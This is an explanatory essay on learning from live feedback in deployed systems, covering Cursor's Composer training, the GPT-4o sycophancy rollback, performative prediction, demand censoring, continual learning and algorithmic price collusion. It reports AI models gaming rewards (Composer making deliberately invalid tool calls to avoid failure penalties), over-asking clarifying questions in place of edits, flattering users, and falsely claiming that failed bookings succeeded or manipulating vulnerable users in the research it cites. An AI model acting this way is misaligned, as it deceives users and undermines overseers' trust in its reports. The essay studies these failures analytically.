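Composer edits program files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor trains the model on its users' interactions. The editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions into rewards, and the training program uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including one built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts collecting data again.

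A full cycle takes about five hours, so users may encounter several versions in one day. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the data come from the version it is training. Older data would make learning harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison, edits by the new version of Composer 1.5 were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. The post gives no sample sizes. The first two measures, like the reward, are based on user behaviour, so they may miss some of the same problems.

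The first failure involved *tool calls*, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, presumably because such examples looked like useless data. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, so it never received the negative reward for failing.

An example with invented numbers shows why a broken call could be the better choice for the model. Suppose success scores +1 and failure scores −1. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, trying has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If a broken call is discarded and counts as 0, it is better than trying on this task and on any other with less than an even chance of success. Cursor's remedy was to keep broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, trying is better, however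 small the chance of success. A penalty of −0.2 would not have been enough, because at 30 percent the broken call would still have scored higher than trying.

Counting a discarded attempt as 0 is only an approximation. Many algorithms subtract an average reward before adjusting how likely an action is, so an attempt with a reward of 0 usually causes an adjustment, while a discarded attempt causes none. If the average over all tasks is +0.2, an attempt with a reward of 0 scores −0.2, and training discourages it slightly. Honest attempts at the hard task average −0.6 after the subtraction, so training makes them rarer, and broken calls replace some of them. If the algorithm instead subtracted the average for that same task, −0.4, the adjustments from honest attempts would cancel out and broken calls would not become more common. Cursor does not say which average it used.

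A bad action can do damage even if it doesn't earn the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if an output of low true quality earns more than the current average but less than the best output, training can stall near it. A reward of 0 on the hard task fits that description because it falls between −0.4 and +1. In a related effect, one group found that discarding answers over a length limit made answers grow too quickly, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong answers in small tests and kept them in.

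In a second, subtler failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, as a good programmer would. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however clear the request became. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring, which a later section covers, and changed the reward.

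It would be wrong to conclude that doing nothing should always carry a penalty. Cursor's older Tab model can either make a suggestion or stay silent. In the simplified version of its reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

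$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ exceeds 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and put up with fewer interruptions. Nobody had asked Tab for a suggestion, so silence cost them little. A Composer user has asked for an edit, and a needless question costs that user time.

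### Do live users expose the cheating?

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users who are trying to finish a job will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Cursor's later experience with simulated training lends this some support. It trained Composer 2.5 partly on artificial tasks, with no real user involved, in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and the original tests supplied the reward. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking on those tasks.

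The argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves but that is in doubt. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have taught Composer this. Cursor credits its own monitoring with discovering the problem with clarifying questions, and does not mention complaints. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and mind it, and there is evidence of problems with both.

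OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

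The tests before release mostly went well, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no formal test measured flattery. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

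Those dates could reassure Cursor somewhat, because two days of wide use, which OpenAI monitored partly through user feedback, revealed what the earlier trial had missed. But the trial users' approval had been misleading, and it was part of the reason OpenAI released the model. This happened even though people updated and tested the model between versions. Nothing would have prompted an automated loop that relied only on average user approval to return to the earlier version.

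A reward can predict users' reactions accurately and still have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that estimates how often people will give an answer a "love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the live rate. But the paper advises against using the score without separate checks on things like factual accuracy, because on its own the score would mainly favour a positive tone. The correlation doesn't show whether the reactions track what is good for people.

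Other failures are invisible to the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book a ticket, and the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model began claiming that bookings had succeeded or trying to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would learn of the failed booking long after giving the rating, perhaps at the airport.

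In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and a minority rated the model highly when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. At that rate, a live trial with 10,000 people would include 200 such users, who would be rating the model highly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to change the behaviour but improved the test results. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

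These experiments show what the incentive can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of how common the result is. Language models played the users, and the descriptions of vulnerable people included plain hints that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, whereas real people give fainter clues. The booking result, however, requires only an ordinary user who cannot see the error message.

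Cursor's claim is therefore strongest when the user is skilled, sees the result soon and bears the consequences of mistakes. A programmer whose code will not run is close to the ideal case. The claim is weaker for a security flaw that surfaces a year later, and it does not help at all when the harm falls on someone who never gives feedback.

### Five ways an operational reward fails

A firm's reward usually covers only the people and accounts in its own data, so harm to anyone else doesn't lower it. The stranded passengers in the highway simulation are one example. In a hypothetical trading example, a broker's learning system sells shares for client A and is rewarded for the price A gets. Selling early and fast saves A \$2,000 but pushes the price down before client B's order, which costs B \$5,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI notes that designers can shift burdens in the same way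 by leaving information out of the state, as when an autonomous car's sensors cover only the road surface and pedestrians have to look after themselves. Where several learning systems set prices, customers may pay more if the systems learn to collude, which a later section covers.

A system can also give too little weight to losses that come later. Suppose a currency dealer's system can earn an extra \$100 a day by quoting one client slightly worse prices, but after 30 days the client leaves, and the dealer permanently loses \$1,000 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the extra income is worth about \$958 and the loss about \$424, so the worse prices look profitable. With a factor of 0.99, the income is worth about \$2,600 and the loss about \$74,000, so they look unprofitable. But Karwowski and colleagues found that flawed rewards did less harm when agents were short-sighted, so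 a firm that makes its system weigh the future more heavily should expect any remaining error in the reward to matter more.

Even a correct reward formula can teach the wrong behavior if rare losses are missing from the data. Suppose a trading strategy earns \$1,000 on most days but loses \$500,000 on one day in 250, at random. It loses about \$1,000 a day on average. Yet a record of 90 trading days has a 70 percent chance of containing no bad day, and a system trained on such a record would learn to trade as much as its limits allowed. A system that runs a warehouse network has the same problem with port closures. Collecting more ordinary days helps only slowly, so people have to account for the rare loss themselves, by training the system on simulated crises or imposing a limit from outside it.

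Most operational rewards combine several measures, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Alibaba's testers treated one percentage point of out-of-stock days as equal to about two days of warehouse time. By that weighting, a policy that saves five days in the warehouse but adds two points of out-of-stock days comes out one day ahead. If a point is really worth three days, the same policy comes out one day behind. There is no record of such an error at Alibaba. The best-documented case of weights going wrong is the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI shifted the balance by adding new signals, without intending to reward flattery. In Pan's simulations, wrong weights were often harmless. True performance fell for one of the four rewards that combined the right measures with the wrong weights, and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered too narrow an area. Nine hand-built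 cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest checking what a reward measures before fine-tuning its weights.

Errors in data collection are easy to miss because the reward formula itself can look sensible. Composer's broken tool calls are one example, and sales records that omit customers who found an empty shelf are another. A trading desk could make the same mistake by scoring a system only on the shares it sells at its asking price. Suppose the system has 1,000 shares to sell and could get \$10.00 for all of them now. It asks for \$10.05 instead, sells 200, and has to sell the other 800 later at \$9.80. The score counts only the first 200 shares and shows a gain of five cents a share, but the average price across all 1,000 is \$9.85, which is 15 cents a share less than selling immediately. The desk can avoid this error by counting every share in the original order at the price it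 eventually sells for.

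## Why does a deployed system drift, and should it keep learning?

A system with a sound reward can still get worse after release because conditions change after testing. *Drift* is a change over time in the environment, the data or the system's behaviour that makes earlier tests less informative. Continued learning can correct some kinds of drift, but it can also cause drift.

### Four sources of drift

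Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why a policy that worked at release may stop working. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What changes | In trading | In logistics |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | Interest rates rise, and bond prices swing more than they did in the training data | A new toll makes the cheapest route expensive |
| The world, in response to the system | Other traders notice a fund's regular selling and lower their bids | Sending more parcels through one depot lengthens its queues |
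| The firm's goals | A bank decides to hold less risk overnight | A retailer decides to put lower emissions ahead of speed |
| The situations the system meets | An exchange halts trading for the first time since launch | A canal closes, and three weeks of shipments arrive together |

An unfamiliar situation can arise even if the world works as before. The canal could always have closed, but it never did during training. With more data, a system will eventually learn about the toll, but it can't learn that the bank now wants less risk until people change the reward.

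Lyft developed its matching system in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, though the system launched too late to be used during the initial collapse. When the pandemic reached North America in early 2020, passenger demand fell sharply. Many drivers kept working for the first weeks because they depended on the income, but then their numbers fell too. Passengers slowly returned over the next two years, but drivers did not return at the same pace, and the recovery varied by neighbourhood. Stimulus payments, new variants and fuel prices each upset the balance again. Earlier learning systems for ride-hailing trained on historical data and might then use the same values for a week. Azagirre and colleagues say Lyft concluded that it needed algorithms that adapt to shocks and local conditions, and that work through long shortages of drivers.

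### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Share price forecasts are another of their examples, because people trade on them and the trades move prices.

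A firm that sees its data shift usually retrains its model on the new data. If $\theta_t$ stands for the current model, the next one is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that arise while the current model is in use, and $\ell$ measures the error. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

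Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the most prominent places to the highest predictions. Prominence then raises the watch time. If a video's quality accounts for $s$ minutes, and each predicted minute adds another $\beta$ minutes, retraining turns a prediction $f_t$ into

$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t$$

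With $s$ at 2 and $\beta$ at 0.5, a prediction of 2 minutes becomes 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. If $\beta$ is the same for every video, the predictions also end up proportional to quality.

If $\beta$ varies between videos, the predictions can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a better video has $s = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, while a worse one has $s = 1.5$ but benefits more from a prominent place, with $\beta = 0.7$. The predictions settle at $s/(1-\beta)$, which is 4 minutes for the better video and 5 for the worse one, and every later retraining reproduces this order.

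Other loops never settle, often because a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a delivery firm forecasts congestion in a tunnel as a number from 0 to 1. If the forecast is above 0.5, its drivers avoid the tunnel, which stays clear, and the result is recorded as 0. Otherwise they all use the tunnel, which jams, and the result is recorded as 1. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever if the firm retrains only on the latest result, but they settle near 0.5 if it retrains on all the results so far. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an abstract version of this example and proves a general result about any learning method whose average error comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. If a firm picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however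 strongly the predictions affect the data. This guarantee doesn't cover using only the latest model.

Keeping old data makes a system slower to adapt when the outside world is changing too. For example, a forecast that averages over three years will be slow to reflect a new toll. Alibaba's ordering system uses a 90-day window, which discards old conditions sooner but leaves less history to dampen a feedback loop.

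### Orders that shrink while demand stays the same

A stable model can also be bad. Suppose a shop sells a product that spoils overnight. Customers want 80 units on half the days and 120 on the other half, so demand averages 100. The shop cannot sell more than it stocks. Its software sets each month's daily order to the previous month's average daily sales, starting at 100.

On quiet days the shop sells 80. On busy days it sells everything it has. Average sales for an order of $q$ units, where $q$ is between 80 and 120, are therefore

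$$\tfrac{1}{2}(80) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

An order of 100 leads to average sales of 90, so the next order is 90. The following orders are 85 and 82.5, and they keep falling toward 80. They follow the same equation as in the video example, with $s$ at 40 and $\beta$ at 0.5. Demand never changes, but the shop's missed sales rise from 10 a day to 20. By the end the forecast looks perfect, because the shop expects to sell 80 units and sells 80 every day, with no waste. A supervisor who judged the software by its forecast error would think it had improved.

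Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe the same pattern in airline tickets. An airline uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for passengers who pay that fare. But some of those passengers buy cheap tickets when they can. High-fare sales fall, the airline reserves fewer seats, more cheap tickets become available, and high-fare sales fall again. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reproduces the effect for stock levels, where orders keep falling after a product first runs out. It calls this result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast, but that safeguard exists only where a manager still reviews the orders.

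Exploration would help the shop. If it orders 120 for a month, it sees demand in full and learns that the average is 100. But if the software then applies its old rule, the decline will start again, with orders of 100 the next month and 90 the month after. To prevent this, the shop also has to treat sales on sold-out days as a minimum for demand.

Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, work out how much exploration this kind of problem needs. When demand comes in large steps, as it does here, no amount of sales data at one stock level can show whether a higher level would be better. If the shop orders 80, the shelf is empty every evening whether 80 customers came or 120. The shop must sometimes order more than its best estimate, but the number of days on which it must do so grows only with the logarithm of the total number of days,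 so going from 100 days to 10,000 roughly doubles it. When demand varies in fine steps, the shop doesn't need to explore deliberately.

The shop could avoid most of this cost by recording whether anyone left without the product. Besbes and Muharremoglu prove that even this yes-or-no record nearly removes the need to explore. They mention that L.L. Bean, an American mail-order retailer, changed its computer system to record lost sales. Amazon and Alibaba correct for lost sales for the same reason. If the shop adds the 20 sales it misses on a busy day to the 100 it makes, it estimates average demand correctly and keeps ordering 100.

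That still may not be the best order. If a missed sale costs more than an unsold unit, the shop should stock 120, and if it costs less, the shop should stock 80. Correcting the data stops the decline, but the shop still needs a rule that weighs the two costs.

Lost sales also make outside changes harder to detect. If busy-day demand rises from 120 to 200 while the shop stocks 80, it still records 80 sales on those days. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) studies methods for ordering stock that detect shifts in demand and then start learning afresh. It points out that sales records cannot show the upper part of the demand range, which is where this change would appear.

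### When changing the data raises the score

The shop's software earns no reward for hiding demand, but some other systems can raise their scores by changing the data they receive.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows why even an ordinary forecaster may have such an incentive. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening after a forecast of 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, since the true chance is then 70 + 5 = 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent has a lower average squared error, about 0.183 compared with 0.188. It overstates the true chance, which is about 77 percent, but it makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

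In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners find such shortcuts. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, instead of by improving its predictions. In finance, a system could raise the value of an asset its owner holds by publicly forecasting that the price will rise.

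In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner has to predict two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Under ordinary training, which adjusts the learner only for its error in the current round, it learned to guess zero. The researchers then trained several learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners guessed above 0.5, because the comparison came late enough to favor those that had made their own task easier.

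Setting the learner to count only immediate reward (a discount factor of 0) was not a reliable defence. In another test, some learning methods still produced behaviour that sacrificed present reward for later gains. In a simulated news service, selecting the best of several learners made readers' interests drift earlier and faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own changes, solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

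Because Krueger and colleagues built these simulations so that a system would do better by shifting the data, the results cannot show how often that is true in business. Still, a firm that runs several versions of a pricing system for three months and keeps the most profitable one is making much the same kind of selection by hand. It could end up with a version that drove away difficult customers, though nobody trained any version to do so. Shifting the data isn't always bad, though. Lyft, for example, wants its system to change where drivers are.

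### Should learning ever stop?

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should keep learning whenever it still receives a reward and no perfect policy is available. They accept a fixed policy for checkers because researchers have solved the game. Most businesses are far more complicated than any policy can represent, so every available policy will be wrong in some situations. The reward helps reveal those errors, and a firm that stops learning from it misses the chance to improve the policy. They also argue that a frozen policy performs worse over time until people notice and retrain it.

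In their own experiment, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. In one version, the joint gradually rusts, so the motor has to push harder. One learner updated its policy throughout 250,000 steps. The researchers saved copies of that policy every 30,000 steps and ran them without updates. Later copies did as well as the learner when the joint stayed clean. When it rusted, the copies got worse while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held across 30 runs.

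The experiment shows that a fixed policy can perform worse over time, but a business policy can often adjust to more changes than those copies could. The pendulum policies received only the rod's position and speed, not a measure of the rust. Alibaba's network receives current demand figures, so its orders can rise with demand even while the network stays the same. A frozen policy like this fails when the right response to its inputs changes, for example when suppliers that used to deliver in a week begin to take three.

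The first argument for freezing a system is that people can test one fixed version at length and catalogue its failures before customers use it. If something goes wrong, they can run the same version on the same inputs and see what happened. *Dejavu* (2025), which describes a robot control system, calls a continuously updated model "a moving target" because its behaviour depends on its whole training history. *Dejavu* keeps the network's weights fixed and lets the robot add successful attempts to a library that it consults later. This makes the network easier to reproduce, but the robot's behaviour still changes as the library grows. An investigator would therefore need a copy of the library too.

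Freezing also protects against bad feedback. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe if malicious users feed it harmful data, or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. In a hypothetical trading case, a rival could make a series of small, losing trades to teach a dealer's system that a pattern of orders is harmless, then profit from a large trade that follows the same pattern. A frozen system would not learn this false lesson. But people can study a fixed rule and adapt to it, as loan applicants do when they work out how a lender's model scores them. A rival that finds a mistake in the frozen policy can exploit it every day until someone changes the policy.

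The dispute is largely about the reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and they acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt learning. But they count click rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback, and such measures can be misleading even when they are accurate. The shop counts its sales correctly, but relying on those sales leads it to order too little. Cursor's records of Composer's edits and OpenAI's counts of thumbs-up ratings had similar problems. The pendulum experiment doesn't test this problem, because its reward is calculated directly from the rod's position and movement and the force applied, so it stays correct however much the joint rusts.

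When the reward is misleading, faster learning does harm sooner. The shop's orders fall from 100 to below 81 in five updates, which take five months if the updates are monthly and five days if they are daily (provided each has enough sales to give a fair average). A system that measures its performance only by the reward has no independent way to detect the error. Behdin and colleagues advise firms to monitor learning systems continuously and keep a fallback policy ready. This advice is sensible, but it weakens their case for letting the system alone decide when to update, because someone outside the system must still be able to overrule it.

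Lyft is probably the best example in favor of letting a deployed system keep learning. Conditions change by the hour, fares and completed trips quickly provide feedback, and people can inspect the learned values. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that learns from users' approval, because approval is a less reliable guide and delaying an update by a few weeks may do little harm.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

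Continued learning has technical problems even when the reward is good. A neural network that learns something new may get worse at something it could do before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. An average score can hide this. Suppose that after an update, a coding agent solves ten tasks it used to fail in a test of 100, but fails six it used to solve. Its score rises by four points, but the product is worse for a user who depends on those six tasks. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes audits that count new failures separately from new successes. It also reports that training a model to give shorter answers can leave accuracy about the same while making the model less likely to disclose hints that influenced its answers. A firm that checked only accuracy would miss that change.

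Some forgetting is useful. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) notes that methods for recommenders often assume that forgetting helps when tastes change. It discusses an approach that measures how well old models do on new data and how well new models do on old data. A retailer may not need a new model to do well on last year's fashions, but it does need the model to do well on data from last year's port closure, because ports can close again.

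Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe losses when networks learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in a reinforcement learning agent that played a repeating sequence of Atari games. One possible cause is that more and more units become inactive. *Maintaining Plasticity* proposes resetting a small fraction of the least useful units throughout training.

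It is unclear how much this matters to businesses, because the experiments used benchmark tasks, often with abrupt switches between them. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem was less serious when the environment changed gradually, as most markets do most of the time. A firm that trains each new version from scratch would not carry the damage forward. The risk is greatest for a deep network that updates the same weights for years, and Lyft's live system does not use such a network.

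### Retraining on a schedule

Periodic retraining lets the firm learn from recent data and still test a fixed version before each release. The firm also keeps the old version in case the new one fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in systems that learn to predict their surroundings, warns that each update can invalidate earlier assumptions. If many sites share a version, they may also fail together.

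Alibaba has published some evidence that its schedule works. In July and August 2025, a period that included retrainings, imported products spent 20 percent less time in the warehouse than in the same months of 2024, before the main rollout, and reportedly did not run out noticeably more often. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not rigorously control for other changes between the two years. They chose July and August because Tmall had no major promotions then, so the results show little about how well the schedule would work during a shock.

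Alibaba's schedule can be slow to respond to a disruption. Suppose that the day after a release, suppliers begin taking three weeks to deliver. The existing policy stays in place for another 45 days. The next policy trains on the latest 90 days of data, half of which predates the change. Only the version after that, about 90 days into the disruption, learns entirely from the new conditions. A firm can shorten the wait by retraining more often, as Nasdaq does weekly for its order type, or by using statistical alarms to trigger an early update, but each extra release needs testing.

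Retraining by itself does not break a feedback loop. The shop's software updates once a month, and a person could approve every new order without noticing anything wrong, because the forecast error keeps falling. This approval would help only if that person also saw a figure from outside the loop, such as a count of customers who left without buying.

Firms can also combine learning during operation with scheduled reviews. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a system learns while in use, people analyse the results, and the firm releases a revised system. They developed this approach for settings such as health apps, where both the users and the technology can change between releases. Online learning can adjust to new users, but people have to redesign the system when the available actions or measurements change. For example, if a retailer introduces same-day delivery, people have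 to give the ordering system a way to request the service and include its cost in the reward before further learning can help.

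## What happens when several learning systems trade or set prices in one market?

When two competing shops both use learning software, each program learns in a market that includes the other. If one cuts its price, the other's earnings change and it adjusts, which changes conditions for the first. Each program may work as its owner intends, to raise profit, while together they overcharge customers or, in trading, drain a sound investment fund. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, so much of the debate is about how closely they resemble real markets.

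### Two sellers in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete for the same customers. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method that keeps a table of $Q(s,a)$ estimates, one for each combination of situation and action. After every period, the method updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

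Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last time, and the action is the next price. With 15 possible prices, each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs start with no information about costs or demand, and they cannot communicate. At first they choose prices at random, but this random exploration gradually decreases to almost zero.

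To see what they can gain, suppose that 1,000 potential customers arrive in each period and a unit costs \$1 to supply. The study's demand formula then gives these profits:

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | \$1.47 | \$1.47 | \$223 | \$223 |
| Joint monopoly | \$1.92 | \$1.92 | \$337 | \$337 |
| A common learned price | \$1.78 | \$1.78 | \$323 | \$323 |
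| A cuts its price | \$1.58 | \$1.78 | \$355 | \$214 |
| The next period | \$1.55 | \$1.55 | \$254 | \$254 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the two earn as much as they could under a single owner. Calvano and colleagues measure where the programs end up between these points with

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

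where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^{N}$ the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ the monopoly profit. At \$1.78 the measure is (323 − 223) / (337 − 223), or 88 percent. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration, the average was between 70 and 90 percent.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut each other. To test this, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In the table, A gains \$32 from the cut and then loses \$69 in the next period alone. Over time, a forced cut from \$1.78 reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and more than 95 percent of forced cuts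 did not increase that profit.

The programs learned this threat without being programmed to make it. In their learned tables, the best response is \$1.78 after both charged \$1.78, but about \$1.55 after one of them charged \$1.58. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, profits fell close to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave little weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.35, $\Delta$ was only 16 percent.

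Adding competitors helped customers somewhat. The measure fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. It also fell below 60 percent when one seller entered and left the market at random, and price cuts were more often profitable in that case.

### How long would this take?

At a middle setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need about eight years, and it would often charge random prices early on. Few firms would tolerate that, even though prices start to rise well before the programs finish learning.

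A firm could first train its program in a simulator, which works for board games, but a pricing program has to coordinate with whichever competitor it meets. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit measure dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, which suggests that most of what a program learns applies only to its old partner. The measure then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore make programs much faster at learning to collude in the market, but collusion would not be immediate.

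Q-learning is also slow, because it updates one entry at a time and each update teaches it nothing about similar prices. Calvano and colleagues chose it because they could see exactly what each program had learned, and they left faster methods to later work. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues note in *Ex Machina* that Cont and Xiong (2024) have since found similar behaviour with deep reinforcement learning, and Fish and colleagues (2024) with language models. The effect is therefore not limited to small tables, although these studies are also simulations.

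Prices can also rise by mistake. A seller whose software ignores competitors when it estimates demand can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, as Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt describe in work that Calvano and colleagues cite. For example, if two shops happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers and may conclude that its customers don't mind paying more. These prices don't depend on a threat of retaliation, so a seller that experimented on its own could discover that a price cut would raise its profit.

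### Evidence from petrol stations

Real markets are much harder to study, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where such software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017 and stations must report their price changes to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors, to infer which stations had adopted the software.

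After stations adopted the software, margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Better demand forecasts do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station with no competitor nearby. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

However, the algorithms at these stations are unknown, and some may not learn at all. A fixed rule could also keep prices high. In the simulated market, seller A gained from its price cut because B kept charging \$1.78 for a whole period. If B had a fixed rule to match any cut within minutes, A would gain almost nothing and would have little reason to cut its price. The German results are therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible.

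### Traders who hold back

Unlike petrol stations, traders in financial markets often cannot see who bought what. They see a price, which also reflects orders from people who trade for unrelated reasons. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning traders could still avoid competing with each other.

In each period of the simulation, two traders know an asset's true value and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. A *market maker*, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, sees only the combined orders and sets the price. Another group of investors buys more when the price is low and less when it is high, without following news about the asset. At the end of the period, everyone learns the true value, and a new asset replaces the old one.

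A simplified example shows why the informed traders would like to hold back. Suppose an asset that normally trades at \$100 is worth \$112, and every unit ordered raises the price by one cent. If the two traders compete, each buys 400 units, the price rises to \$108, and each earns 400 × 4 = \$1,600. If each buys only 300, the price stops at \$106 and each earns 300 × 6 = \$1,800. But if one buys 300, the other can buy 450 at \$107.50 and earn \$2,025. The first then earns \$1,350, less than if both had competed.

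The simulated traders learned restraint in every type of market that the researchers tried, but they did so in two different ways.

#### When prices reveal what others did

If noise traders place small orders and there are many price-driven investors, the price is a good clue to what the other informed trader did. In the example, a price of \$106 for an asset worth \$112 suggests that both held back, while \$107.50 suggests that at least one did not. Under the learned policies, both traders placed small orders after a moderate price movement and traded aggressively for a while after a large one. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*.

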